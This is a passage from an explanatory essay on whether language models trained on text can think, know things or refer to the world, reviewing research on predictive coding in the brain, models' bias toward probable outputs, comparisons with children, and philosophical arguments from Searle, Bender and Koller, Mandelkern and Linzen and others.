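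The genome could not encode everything our ancestors needed to know, so they evolved brains that learn. On Alexander's account, those brains learn largely by predicting what the senses will register next. They learn ordinary methods, such as carrying the one in addition. Someone adding two numbers isn't thinking about having children or about what she will hear next. A monk can even choose celibacy with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction.

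Alexander compares AI companies to evolution. Calling a model a "next-token predictor" describes what it was trained to do, just as calling a person a "reproducer" describes what evolution selected for, and neither label describes how they think. He admits that reproduction isn't the exact counterpart of next-token prediction, which is closer to the brain's prediction of its own senses. At that level, people are predictors too.

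He illustrates how little a target reveals about the mechanism with research on how Anthropic's model Claude predicts line breaks. The network represents its position in the line as a point on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares this position with other quantities by, in effect, rotating the helix.

Like the Dallas example, this counts against the idea that such a network contains only word statistics. But Alexander also claims that prediction, in people and in AIs, produces what looks like "good, normal thinking", and a method of counting characters can't establish that. The networks that learned taxi routes through an impossible Manhattan also learned by prediction. One of Alexander's readers, commenting at Astral Codex Ten, defended the more modest conclusion that knowing a model is a next-token predictor doesn't help us decide whether it is intelligent.

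### Whether the brain learns by predicting

Alexander relies on a theory called predictive coding, which Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, describes as one of the most prominent theories of how the brain learns. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register and compares the prediction with the signal that arrives. The difference is the prediction error. In the usual version, higher levels of the brain, which handle things like meaning, send predictions down to lower levels, which handle things like sounds, and the lower levels send errors back up. The brain uses the errors to correct its present interpretation and improve its future predictions.

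People can predict words. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022), 50 people guessed each of the 5,113 words in the transcript of a half-hour podcast from the ten words before it. They were right 28% of the time, while always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. Words that were easier for people to predict also tended to be easier for GPT-2 to predict (the correlation was 0.79), and the most popular human guess matched GPT-2's top guess for 49% of words.

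This shows what people can do when asked to guess. To test whether they also predict while just listening, Goldstein and colleagues played the podcast to nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes on or in their brains. They represented each word's meaning as a list of numbers, which they used to estimate the brain's activity at different moments. The estimates were better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began, as if the brain had already prepared for it.

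A simpler explanation is that the word before "Holmes" is often "Sherlock", so the numbers for "Holmes" help to estimate a brain's response to "Sherlock" even if the listener predicts nothing. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested this by repeating the analysis with the sound of the speech in place of brain activity. A sound recording can't predict anything, but the numbers for a word still helped to estimate the sound that came before it. In most of the recordings, they helped more when the word was predictable, a pattern researchers had taken as a further sign of prediction in the brain. Listeners may still predict upcoming words, but this method can't establish whether they do.

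*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared language models with the brain more directly. The researchers gave 43 models sentences that people had read or heard while their brain activity was recorded, and tested how well each model's internal activity predicted the recordings. The largest version of GPT-2 came close to the best score that noise in the data allowed in two of three datasets, and reached about a third of it in the other. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language.

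Two systems can develop similar features for different reasons. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, compared 97 sets of features from language-processing systems with brain scans of five people listening to stories. Features that were good for predicting the next word matched the brain better, but so did features that were useful for many other language tasks, including translation into German. Within a single model, the late layers, which are best at predicting the next word, matched the brain less well than the middle layers. Antonello and Huth concluded that predicting words is one of many ways to discover useful features of language. They accept that the brain may use predictive coding, but deny that this kind of match is evidence for it.

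Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found a more basic problem in the data Schrimpf and colleagues had used. The original analysis had put sentences from the same passage into both the training set and the test set. Because brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, whatever the person is reading, a baseline with information only about which sentences were close together, and none about language, did as well as GPT-2 or better. When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages for testing, this baseline's score fell to zero. The link between predicting words and matching the brain also disappeared among models that take context into account. They stress that this applies to three datasets, and that studies with longer recordings have more often found such a link.

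Other recent results are mixed. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* found that the order of a model's layers corresponds to the order in which responses unfold in a language area of the brain. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* used sentences designed to separate the effect of a sentence's structure from that of its words. On the sentence pairs that tested structure, a model that labelled who did what to whom matched the brain modestly well, while a transformer did not match it at all.

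There is good evidence that people predict words, but not yet that the brain learns language mainly by predicting them. This weakens Alexander's version of the parity argument more than the general one, because people would still learn a great deal by copying even if the brain learned in some other way.

### What people take from others' words

Nobody remembers being born, so everyone who knows their date of birth learned it from other people or a document. Most of us also rely on others for the age of the Earth, the cause of malaria and nearly all of history.

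Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, cite evidence that children at first accept what others tell them about the world, and revise those beliefs only when other evidence directly contradicts them. Children and adults also "overimitate", copying every step of a complicated action, even steps that don't contribute to the result.

But children can also imitate selectively. When they want to learn a skill, they tend to leave out a demonstrator's mistakes and copy what the person was trying to do. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's distinction between imitation and emulation, and suggests that pretraining is closer to emulation. One difference is that a child can usually watch the demonstrator at work, while a network mostly gets finished text.

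People also know less than they think about how things work, and can easily mistake being able to use a device for understanding it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After trying to write step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

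Most people can't explain everything they talk about, so we can't require a model to do so before we grant that it knows anything. In research on the illusion of explanatory depth, people overestimated how well they understood things, but they were much less overconfident about plain facts such as the names of capital cities. The finding is therefore better evidence about how shallow human understanding can be than about propositional knowledge. Participants also lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain, so they could recognise the gap when the task exposed it.

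### Where the error comes from

Children need far less language than models do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will hear about 73 million in ten years. A model trained on ten trillion words has processed more than 100,000 times as many. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024) also point out in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* that children learn by interacting with people and through several senses at once.

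The comparison may be unfair, because evolution has shaped a newborn's brain, while a network starts from random numbers. Some researchers therefore think that training a model resembles evolution more than childhood, although *Symbols and grounding in large language models* notes a lack of experiments on this. Even so, a learner that needs more data can still end up knowing something. The amount of data matters more to the gaming problem, because more data makes a copied answer more likely.

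A more important difference is what the predictions are checked against. A child who expects a pan to be cold finds out she was wrong when it burns her. In pretraining, a model's predictions are always checked against text, even when the text is wrong.

Alexander blurs this difference by suggesting that a child learns to add partly because addition correctly predicts what her teacher will say after "three plus three is", though he admits that this oversimplifies. The child's prediction is checked against someone else's words, just as a network's is. But if the teacher said "seven", the child could count apples and find that the answer is six. A network in pretraining has no objects to count, though it does have other texts that contradict the teacher.

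Yiu and colleagues similarly distinguish transmitting what people already believe from finding out what is true. Perception and scientific theories aim at truth, because evidence can show that they are wrong. In 2023 they wrote that nothing in the training of language models was designed for that purpose. This is less true of models since trained on answers checked for correctness. Such checking is easy to automate for mathematics and code, but much harder for most of what people ask about.

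### Likely answers and unlikely ones

If training on text shapes a model, its mistakes should show it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used the same evolutionary comparison as Alexander but drew a different lesson from it. Humans walk on two legs with a body plan that evolved for four, and many of us have bad backs as a result. Evolution's target doesn't describe what a person is thinking, but it can still explain some of her problems. ("Autoregression" is another name for predicting each token from the ones before it.)

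"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that language models would do better when the task, the input or the correct answer was common in text, even on tasks where this should make no difference. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. A shift of 12 is no harder than a shift of 13, but 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when it was 12, the model produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

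| Task for GPT-4 | Common or likely case | Accuracy | Rare or unlikely case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | likely sentence as the answer | 51% | unlikely words as the answer | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | likely sentence as the answer | 97% | unlikely words as the answer | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | most common variant | 42% | rare variant | 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | likely sentence as the input | 21% | unlikely words as the input | 11% |

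GPT-4 made similar mistakes in arithmetic. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when McCoy and colleagues changed the numbers to 7/5 and 31, which give a formula with no special use, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

People also rely on what is likely. They miss typing errors, for example, because they read the word they expected. But someone who has learned how shift ciphers work can decode nonsense with a pencil, although it may take her longer than a sensible message would. If she could decode only sensible sentences, we would suspect that she was working out a few letters and guessing the rest. Her correct answers would then depend partly on the message being what people usually write. Guessing facts this way would be dangerous, because the truth is sometimes unlikely.

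GPT-4 is an old model, and McCoy and colleagues left the effects of post-training for later work. In their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), they tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained specifically to reason. It did much better on many of the tasks, but it still did better on more probable cases. Training for reasoning had reduced the influence of text prediction without removing it. We would have to test current models to find out how much remains.

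### Teapots and blickets

Yiu and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask how intelligent a language model is, as if it were an individual. They compare models to writing, print and libraries, which are technologies for passing on what people have already found out. On this view, models should be good at imitation and poor at innovation, which requires going beyond existing information. They tested this prediction by comparing models with children.

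In one experiment, participants had to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler most with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. In a separate task, participants chose which object went best with the compass, and the ruler was correct. The researchers tested 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults on a series of such problems, then gave the same questions to several models.

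| Participant | Chose the object that goes with the usual tool | Chose the object that would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Guessing among three options would be right a third of the time, so the 9% score for text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, is evidence of a strong bias towards the wrong object. GPT-4 did far better, scoring nine points below the children, a gap not much larger than the uncertainty in the two scores. These results fit the view that models depend on associations between words, but they don't suggest a fixed limit, since the newest model tested came close to the children.

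An earlier version of the paper, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), describes experiments with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. The machine and the word were new to the children, so they couldn't rely on what others had told them. Even four-year-olds worked out which blocks were blickets by trying them. The researchers then gave language models a written description of the evidence the children had produced, and the models struggled to work out the rule. Since the models had the same evidence, being unable to touch the blocks can't fully explain their difficulty.

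In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and others reported that newer models reliably found the rule when a single blicket was enough to turn on the machine, but often missed it when the machine needed a combination. Adults showed a similar bias, so a model can do worse than a child at this task and still resemble an adult. It is also hard to say that the mathematical agent that settled some open Erdős problems only passed on what people had already discovered.

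### Unfair comparisons in both directions

Critics who say that a model fails to think as people do are often comparing it to a person who is always logical and attentive. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this mistake "anthropofabulation", because it combines taking humans as the standard with making up how well they perform. He first described it in research on animals and later applied it to machines.

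For example, Alexander's readers argued about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Researchers had asked models to write out every move for stacks of up to 20 discs. One reader objected that 20 discs require over a million moves, which no human could write out without a mistake. Another replied that the models had already failed with 8 discs, and that most people could easily do those 255 moves in their heads. That seems to greatly overestimate most people. To compare the two fairly, we would have to give people the same puzzle under the same conditions, as Yiu and colleagues did when they checked that children could also solve the tool problems from a written description alone.

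A model that passes a test designed for humans may lack other abilities that people who pass it usually have. McCoy and colleagues warn that such tests can reveal abilities that models share with us while missing weaknesses peculiar to models. For example, someone who can decode a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places can almost always decode a shift of 12, so an examiner testing humans has no reason to try both. An examiner who tested GPT-4 only on the shift of 13 would have got the wrong idea of what it could do.

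## Whether words learned from text can be about the world

When a chatbot writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia", a reader takes "Canberra" to refer to a city. Some critics think the word refers to the city only because the reader interprets it that way. Their objection would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

1. To know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a system must have an internal state that is about Canberra.
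2. A language model trained on text has dealt only with words.
3. Dealing only with words cannot give a system a state that is about a city.
4. Therefore the model does not know that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

The first premise is hard to deny. Someone who recites the sentence in a language she doesn't speak may be saying something true, but being able to recite it doesn't mean she knows it. Philosophers call being about something "intentionality", and say that a word "refers" to what it stands for. "Grounding" is whatever connects the word to that thing. Most of the argument has been about whether text can provide grounding.

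### The Chinese room

Searle devised the Chinese room in response to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he did not, even though that isn't in the story. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

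Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. People outside give him a story and questions about it, both in Chinese, along with rules in English for choosing which characters to pass back. He doesn't know that the characters he receives are a story and questions, or that the ones he returns are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands only the English. In answering the Chinese questions, he has done everything that a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

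According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rules, the paper and the stored characters, and this whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. The part of him that handles English knows that the stories are about hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese has only rules about which squiggle follows which.

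This answer assumes that nothing inside a person could understand what the person doesn't. But a man might work through a chess program in his head without realising that the numbers stood for pieces. He couldn't tell us who was winning, even though his calculation would keep track of the game. That doesn't prove that anything in him understands chess, but it shows that asking him is not a reliable way to find out what the calculation achieves.

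In the robot reply, the computer is inside a machine with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle takes this as an admission that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself in the computer's place. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only following rules about the characters' shapes.

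The brain simulator reply supposes that the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes and has the man open and close valves according to a rule book. He thinks it is absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not the causal powers that produce understanding, and compares it to a simulated storm, which doesn't get anything wet.

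Searle agrees that if a robot behaved just like a person, we should credit it with a mind until we had a reason not to. He thinks finding out it was running a formal program would be such a reason. So he accepts behaviour as evidence of a mind, as in the evidential reading of the imitation argument, but thinks what we know about computers outweighs it.

Searle's argument is aimed at functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that someone who rejects his link between understanding and consciousness could hold that running a program creates understanding without consciousness. Much of the argument's appeal comes from imagining being the man in the room, but if understanding doesn't require consciousness, how it feels to be him doesn't settle whether anything there understands Chinese. Searle also never identifies the causal powers that brains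 have and programs lack, so his argument can't explain what would make a state be about Canberra.

### A dictionary, an octopus and a parrot

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have any meaning apart from the meaning people give them, a question he called the symbol grounding problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell his example of someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of shapes she looks up leads only to other strings, never to the things they stand for. Unlike Searle, Harnad thought the problem affected only programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he hoped that combining them with neural networks would solve it.

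Language models are neural networks, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a similar problem arises for them. A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Unlike most symbols in older programs, then, the vectors are not arbitrary labels. But they record how words relate to other words, so the model seems to have only a better-organised dictionary.

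The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. They imagined two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and begins to impersonate one of them. It makes convincing small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, it has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They concluded that a system trained only on the form of language could not learn its meaning, however large it became.

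The bear example is a poor guide to what language models can do. The octopus has read only the messages of two people who presumably never discussed bears, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of advice about bears, which a current chatbot can repeat or adapt. So the octopus fails partly because it lacks text about bears, which is different from lacking contact with bears. Bender and Koller could reply that even good advice about bears would not mean anything to the octopus. The real disagreement is over that claim, and the octopus's failure to give advice does not help to settle it.

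In 2021 Bender and others called language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that the phrase describes a system that joins pieces of language according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. People now often use it to say that models merely repeat their training text. That is a different claim and is easier to refute, since a system could produce a new sentence and still be a stochastic parrot in the original sense.

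Gomes and Shyam reply that knowledge doesn't require direct contact with its objects. People can use what they already know as evidence for something further, and the texts that models learn from reflect centuries of observation. Most people who know what swords are have never wielded one, any more than a parrot that says "sword" has. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks knowledge requires personal acquaintance, but it doesn't yet explain how the word "sword", as a model uses it, comes to be connected with swords.

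### What connects a name to its bearer

Suppose ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail shaped like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend, Luke, sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke has said something false about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The ants haven't said anything, although someone can read a meaning into their trail. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask whether a language model's output is more like the ants' trail or Luke's message.

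Luke has never met Peano. He learned the name from a single sentence in an unreliable article, and the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is really true of Gödel. If his beliefs determined whom he was talking about, he would be talking about Gödel and would be right. But we judge that he is wrong about Peano, so something other than his beliefs must connect the name to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen draw on externalism, a tradition in the philosophy of language that began with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. On this view, a word can refer to something because of the word's history. People gave Peano his name, others picked it up from them, and a chain of uses leads to the article and then to Luke. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that its rivers contain a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, "water"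 referred to XYZ there and to H₂O on Earth, although speakers on both had the same beliefs. Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. They still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they defer to people who can.

If externalism is right, the third premise of the objection is too simple. People used the words in a training set to refer to things, so the words are more than bare shapes. The history of the word "Peano" leads back to Peano whether or not the model has access to that history, just as it does for Luke.

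The question then is whether a language model belongs to the community whose uses of "Peano" lead back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to settle this, but they argue that the usual reasons for saying no are weak. A speaker may need to draw suitable inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but a model can learn these because they are connections between words. A speaker may also need to intend to use a word as others do. If this means consciously thinking about her linguistic community, young children would not qualify. A less demanding intention might be enough, and it is unclear whether a model could have one.

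Mandelkern and Linzen end with the imaginary case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages, including "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that Izzy's words refer to things he has never encountered. I find this persuasive about sensory isolation. But Izzy is a human being who apparently wants to leave, and our willingness to count him as a speaker may depend on that. His case shows that having only text as input need not prevent reference, but not that every system with such input can refer.

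### Libraries and librarians

Even if a model's words refer to things in the world, the model may know no more than the encyclopedia in Shanahan's comparison. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine what they call bibliotechnism, the view, suggested by Yiu and colleagues, that models are only technologies for passing on what people have written.

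When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her word refers to the poet, and so does the same word in every printed copy of her book. Lederman and Mahowald call the meaning of her original word basic and the meaning of the copies derivative. By their definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce words with basic meaning. Copies can have derivative meaning even if no one supervises the copying. If a page falls out of the biography into a faulty photocopier that happens to be running, the copies still refer to Shakespeare.

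Language models write new sentences, which a photocopier can't do, and this seems to be a problem for bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald defend the view by considering simpler programs. One copies single words at random from human text. Each word still refers, but if the program produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it would be by accident, and they think the string would not be a meaningful sentence. A second program replaces the name in a sentence that a person wrote, so it might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is meaningful and false, even if nobody has ever thought it. Its words get their reference from earlier uses, and it gets its structure from the original sentence. They argue that a language model's new sentences can likewise have derivative meaning if the model reliably preserves the right higher-level features of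 its training text.

Newly invented names are harder for a bibliotechnist to explain. Suppose a user asks a model to write two short computer programs and make up a name for each. The model names them Trevnik and Oslup, and later writes that Trevnik is faster. "Trevnik" seems to refer to the first program. But no one had used the word for that program before, so its reference can't have been copied from the training text.

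A bibliotechnist could say that the model has copied the human practice of naming things, or that the user gives the name its reference by accepting it. Lederman and Mahowald think these additions make bibliotechnism more complicated, and worse at predicting what models do, than the hypothesis that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They also appeal to interpretationism, which holds that a system has these states if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. If interpretationism is true, new names are evidence that models have these states.

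How much evidence they provide depends on how likely we think interpretationism is. Someone who thinks that beliefs require more than a good explanation of behaviour can accept that "Trevnik" refers and still deny that the model believes anything about it. But the case rules out a simple comparison with a photocopier, because the model has to keep the name attached to the right program throughout the conversation and could not have learned from any earlier text which program that was.

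### How training might make a state about something

If a state inside a model is about Burundi, we should be able to explain how it came to be about Burundi. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish referential grounding, which connects a system's representations to the things they stand for, from four other kinds of grounding that people often confuse with it. The other four involve perception and action, relations between words, communication, and knowledge. They argue that the grounding problem is about referential grounding, and that a model's training history can provide it.

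Some theories explain what a representation is about partly by its function. A thermometer's reading goes up with the temperature of the room, but it also goes up if someone holds a match to the bulb. We say that the reading is about the room's temperature, and is wrong when someone uses a match, because the thermometer's job is to measure the room. No one designs the states inside a neural network to do particular jobs, but training can give a state a job by strengthening it because it carries information that helps the network succeed.

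Pretraining on the old newspaper would reward "Bonn" as the capital of Germany, but in post-training a rater who knows some geography would reward "Berlin". If training strengthens a state because it helps the model give true answers about Germany, the state acquires a function that involves Germany and not only the text. The state would be wrong about Germany if it failed to carry out that function. Lederman and Mahowald describe the central idea as human raters passing on a standard of truth to the model.

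Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this mainly to models trained on human ratings, and they do not claim that such models understand or know anything. Their account depends on what raters reward. A rater who prefers confident answers, or who thinks Germany's capital is still Bonn, passes on a standard other than factual accuracy. Checking a program by running it seems closer to what the theory requires, because the result depends on the program's behaviour.

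*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether a model could have been just as successful without referential grounding. If so, grounding would not explain its success. We can test this only for particular internal states. The experiments on Othello networks show how, because changing a network's internal record of the board changed the moves it predicted. If changing a language model's record of where Burundi is similarly changed its predictions, that would show that the model uses the record. To show that the record's function is to track Burundi, we would also need to know that it developed because it was accurate.

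### Whether meaning requires an intention

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that neither history nor training is enough. They claim that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita looks up and says "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen a flying mammal, but everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and naturally assumes she is talking about that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect us to judge that she has said something false, and the best explanation is that she meant the animal. The truth of many other sentences also depends on what the speaker means. "Malik is quite tall" can be true if Sita means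 tall for a five-year-old and false if she means tall for a person.

They then extend the point to all words. A string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so something has to determine which language its producer is using. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. They accept that a speaker's intention can be implicit, even something she couldn't state, but they think even borrowing a name requires an intention. Kripke said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it to refer to the emperor. Luke's use of "Peano" refers to Peano partly because he means to use the name as the article did.

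These examples make a good case that intentions select one meaning when several are available, but it is less clear that a sentence has no meaning without them. Software at a railway station may assemble the announcement "The next train to Oxford leaves at 10.14" from a timetable and recorded words. Perhaps nobody intended to say that sentence. Yet it is about Oxford, and passengers who miss the train because it left at 10.04 can complain that the announcement was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could trace its meaning to the people who designed the system, as they trace the meaning of a photocopy to whoever wrote the original. But if designers' general intentions are enough to give meaning to a sentence they never considered, then the intentions of a chatbot's developers, who intend it to answer questions in English, might be enough for its sentences too.

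Their second premise depends on several claims about how models work. They point out that tokens often don't correspond to meaningful parts of words, and that the same architecture can process proteins or brain scans as easily as language, so nothing in the vectors marks them as words. They say a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether it refers to an animal or sports equipment. They also argue that since training rewards predicting tokens, any beliefs a model had would be about tokens.

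The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that a model starts with. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that models represent tokens differently depending on the surrounding text. The later vectors for "bat" can differ between a question about flying mammals and one about baseball. The architecture's flexibility doesn't prove much either, because what a network represents may depend on its training data as well as on how its parts could have been used. Inferring from the training objective that a model's states are only about tokens commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

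Hattiangadi and Schoubye also define implicit attitudes in a way that a model might satisfy. On their account, an implicit belief consists of internal units that correspond to things and have properties that vary with the properties of those things. An implicit intention is a connection from internal representations to behaviour. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activated candidate rhymes before it began the second line of a couplet. Van Duijn and colleagues report that suppressing the planned word or inserting another one changed the line. This shows that a model can have internal states that control what it will write several words later, so we can't rule out implicit intentions just by describing how tokens are sampled. However, planning to end a line with a certain word is not the same as intending to say something about the world.

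Even if the argument succeeded, chatbots would still be useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give the output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, and that they can learn true things this way. For example, someone who asked whether any mammals can fly would naturally take "bat" in the answer to mean the animal. On this view, the reader may gain knowledge from the answer even though the model has said nothing.

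One objection to Lederman and Mahowald starts from an imagined community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If that community's text had exactly the same statistics as ours, a model trained on it would have the same weights and outputs as a model trained on ours. The objection is that the weights are therefore not sensitive to meaning. But Putnam's two planets already showed that people with the same beliefs can refer to different liquids, so an externalist would expect identical weights to be compatible with different references. The example shows that the weights alone don't fix what a model's words refer to, but not that the words refer to nothing.

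### How much meaning the form of text reveals

To give English* the same statistics as English, we would have to change more than a few meanings. If "rain" meant sunshine, people would stop writing that rain had made them wet, unless "wet" had also changed meaning. Text therefore carries much information about how meanings are related. The cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in such relations, and that this is why we can understand words like "quark" and "justice" without having perceived what they stand for.

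Van Duijn and colleagues describe two experiments that support part of this view. Mostafa Abdou and others found that text-only models represent colour words in a pattern that resembles how people perceive the colours. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a grid written out as text. The model could then use other direction words correctly, even when they rotated the whole grid, but not when they scrambled which words went with which directions.

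The rotated grid suggests how text and the world might both contribute to what words mean. GPT-3 had learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and it needed only a few examples to tell which was which. Similarly, a hiker whose map has no compass arrow can orient it by recognising a single hill. Without the hill, she would know the layout of the area but not which way to walk.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), William Merrill and others tried to prove how much can be learned from form alone. They studied a learner that can find out whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Computer code contains this information when a programmer writes a line asserting that two expressions are equal. The learner must give two expressions the same representation exactly when they mean the same thing.

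The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2 + 3" does. It goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and groups each one with the first that equals it. But in many languages an expression's value depends on its context, as the value of a variable such as *x* depends on earlier lines of code. Merrill and others proved that for some classes of such languages no procedure can always succeed. The learner can check only finitely many contexts before it answers, and two expressions may differ in meaning only in a context it has not checked.

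A year later, Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Linzen reached a more hopeful result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022). One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog". They assumed that the people who write the training text are truthful and try to be informative, so they usually avoid adding a sentence that tells the reader nothing new. Saying "Rex is a dog" after "Rex is a poodle" is then as pointless as saying "Rex is a dog" twice. For an ideal language model, which matches the probabilities of the text exactly, they proved that a sentence x entails a sentence y if and only if

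p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that writers who have just written "Rex is a dog" repeat it once for every 1,000 times they stop there. If they also add "Rex is a dog" after "Rex is a poodle" once for every 1,000 times they stop, the two rates are equal, so "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog". If they add "Rex is friendly" after "Rex is a poodle" 50 times for every 1,000 stops, but hardly ever write "Rex is friendly" twice in a row, the rates differ, so being a poodle doesn't entail being friendly.

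The two results don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions.

| | 2021 result | 2022 result |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner gets | Whether expressions are equal in particular contexts | The exact probabilities of whole texts |
| Assumption about the source | None about why anyone writes what they write | Writers are truthful and avoid redundancy |
| What the learner must recover | A representation of every expression that preserves sameness of meaning | Whether one sentence entails another |
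| Result | Possible if values never depend on context, but sometimes impossible if they do | Possible in principle |

The 2022 proof works because writers' choices reflect what they know and want to communicate, the kind of information that Bender and Koller thought a learner could not get from form. But the proof concerns an ideal model. When Merrill and others tried a similar test on real language models in 2024, it detected entailments well above chance, though only after they reversed its direction. They suggested that the original theory had not allowed for how often people repeat or explain what they have just said.

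Neither theorem shows whether a model's words refer to anything. Entailment is a relation between sentences, and it would still hold if we consistently swapped the things the words stood for. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the related point that an electrical switch can follow the same pattern as the logical rules for "and" without meaning anything by it. So the theorems help someone who thinks that meaning consists in relations between concepts, but anyone who thinks it also requires a connection to the world still has to find one, whether in the history of the words, in post-training or in something like the hiker's hill.

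### When models see and act

The second premise of the objection, that a model has dealt only with words, is no longer true of many systems. Current chatbots accept pictures, and agents run software and observe the results, whereas the octopus could only listen to a cable. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it. Its use of "file" and "delete" has consequences that don't depend on what anyone has written about files.

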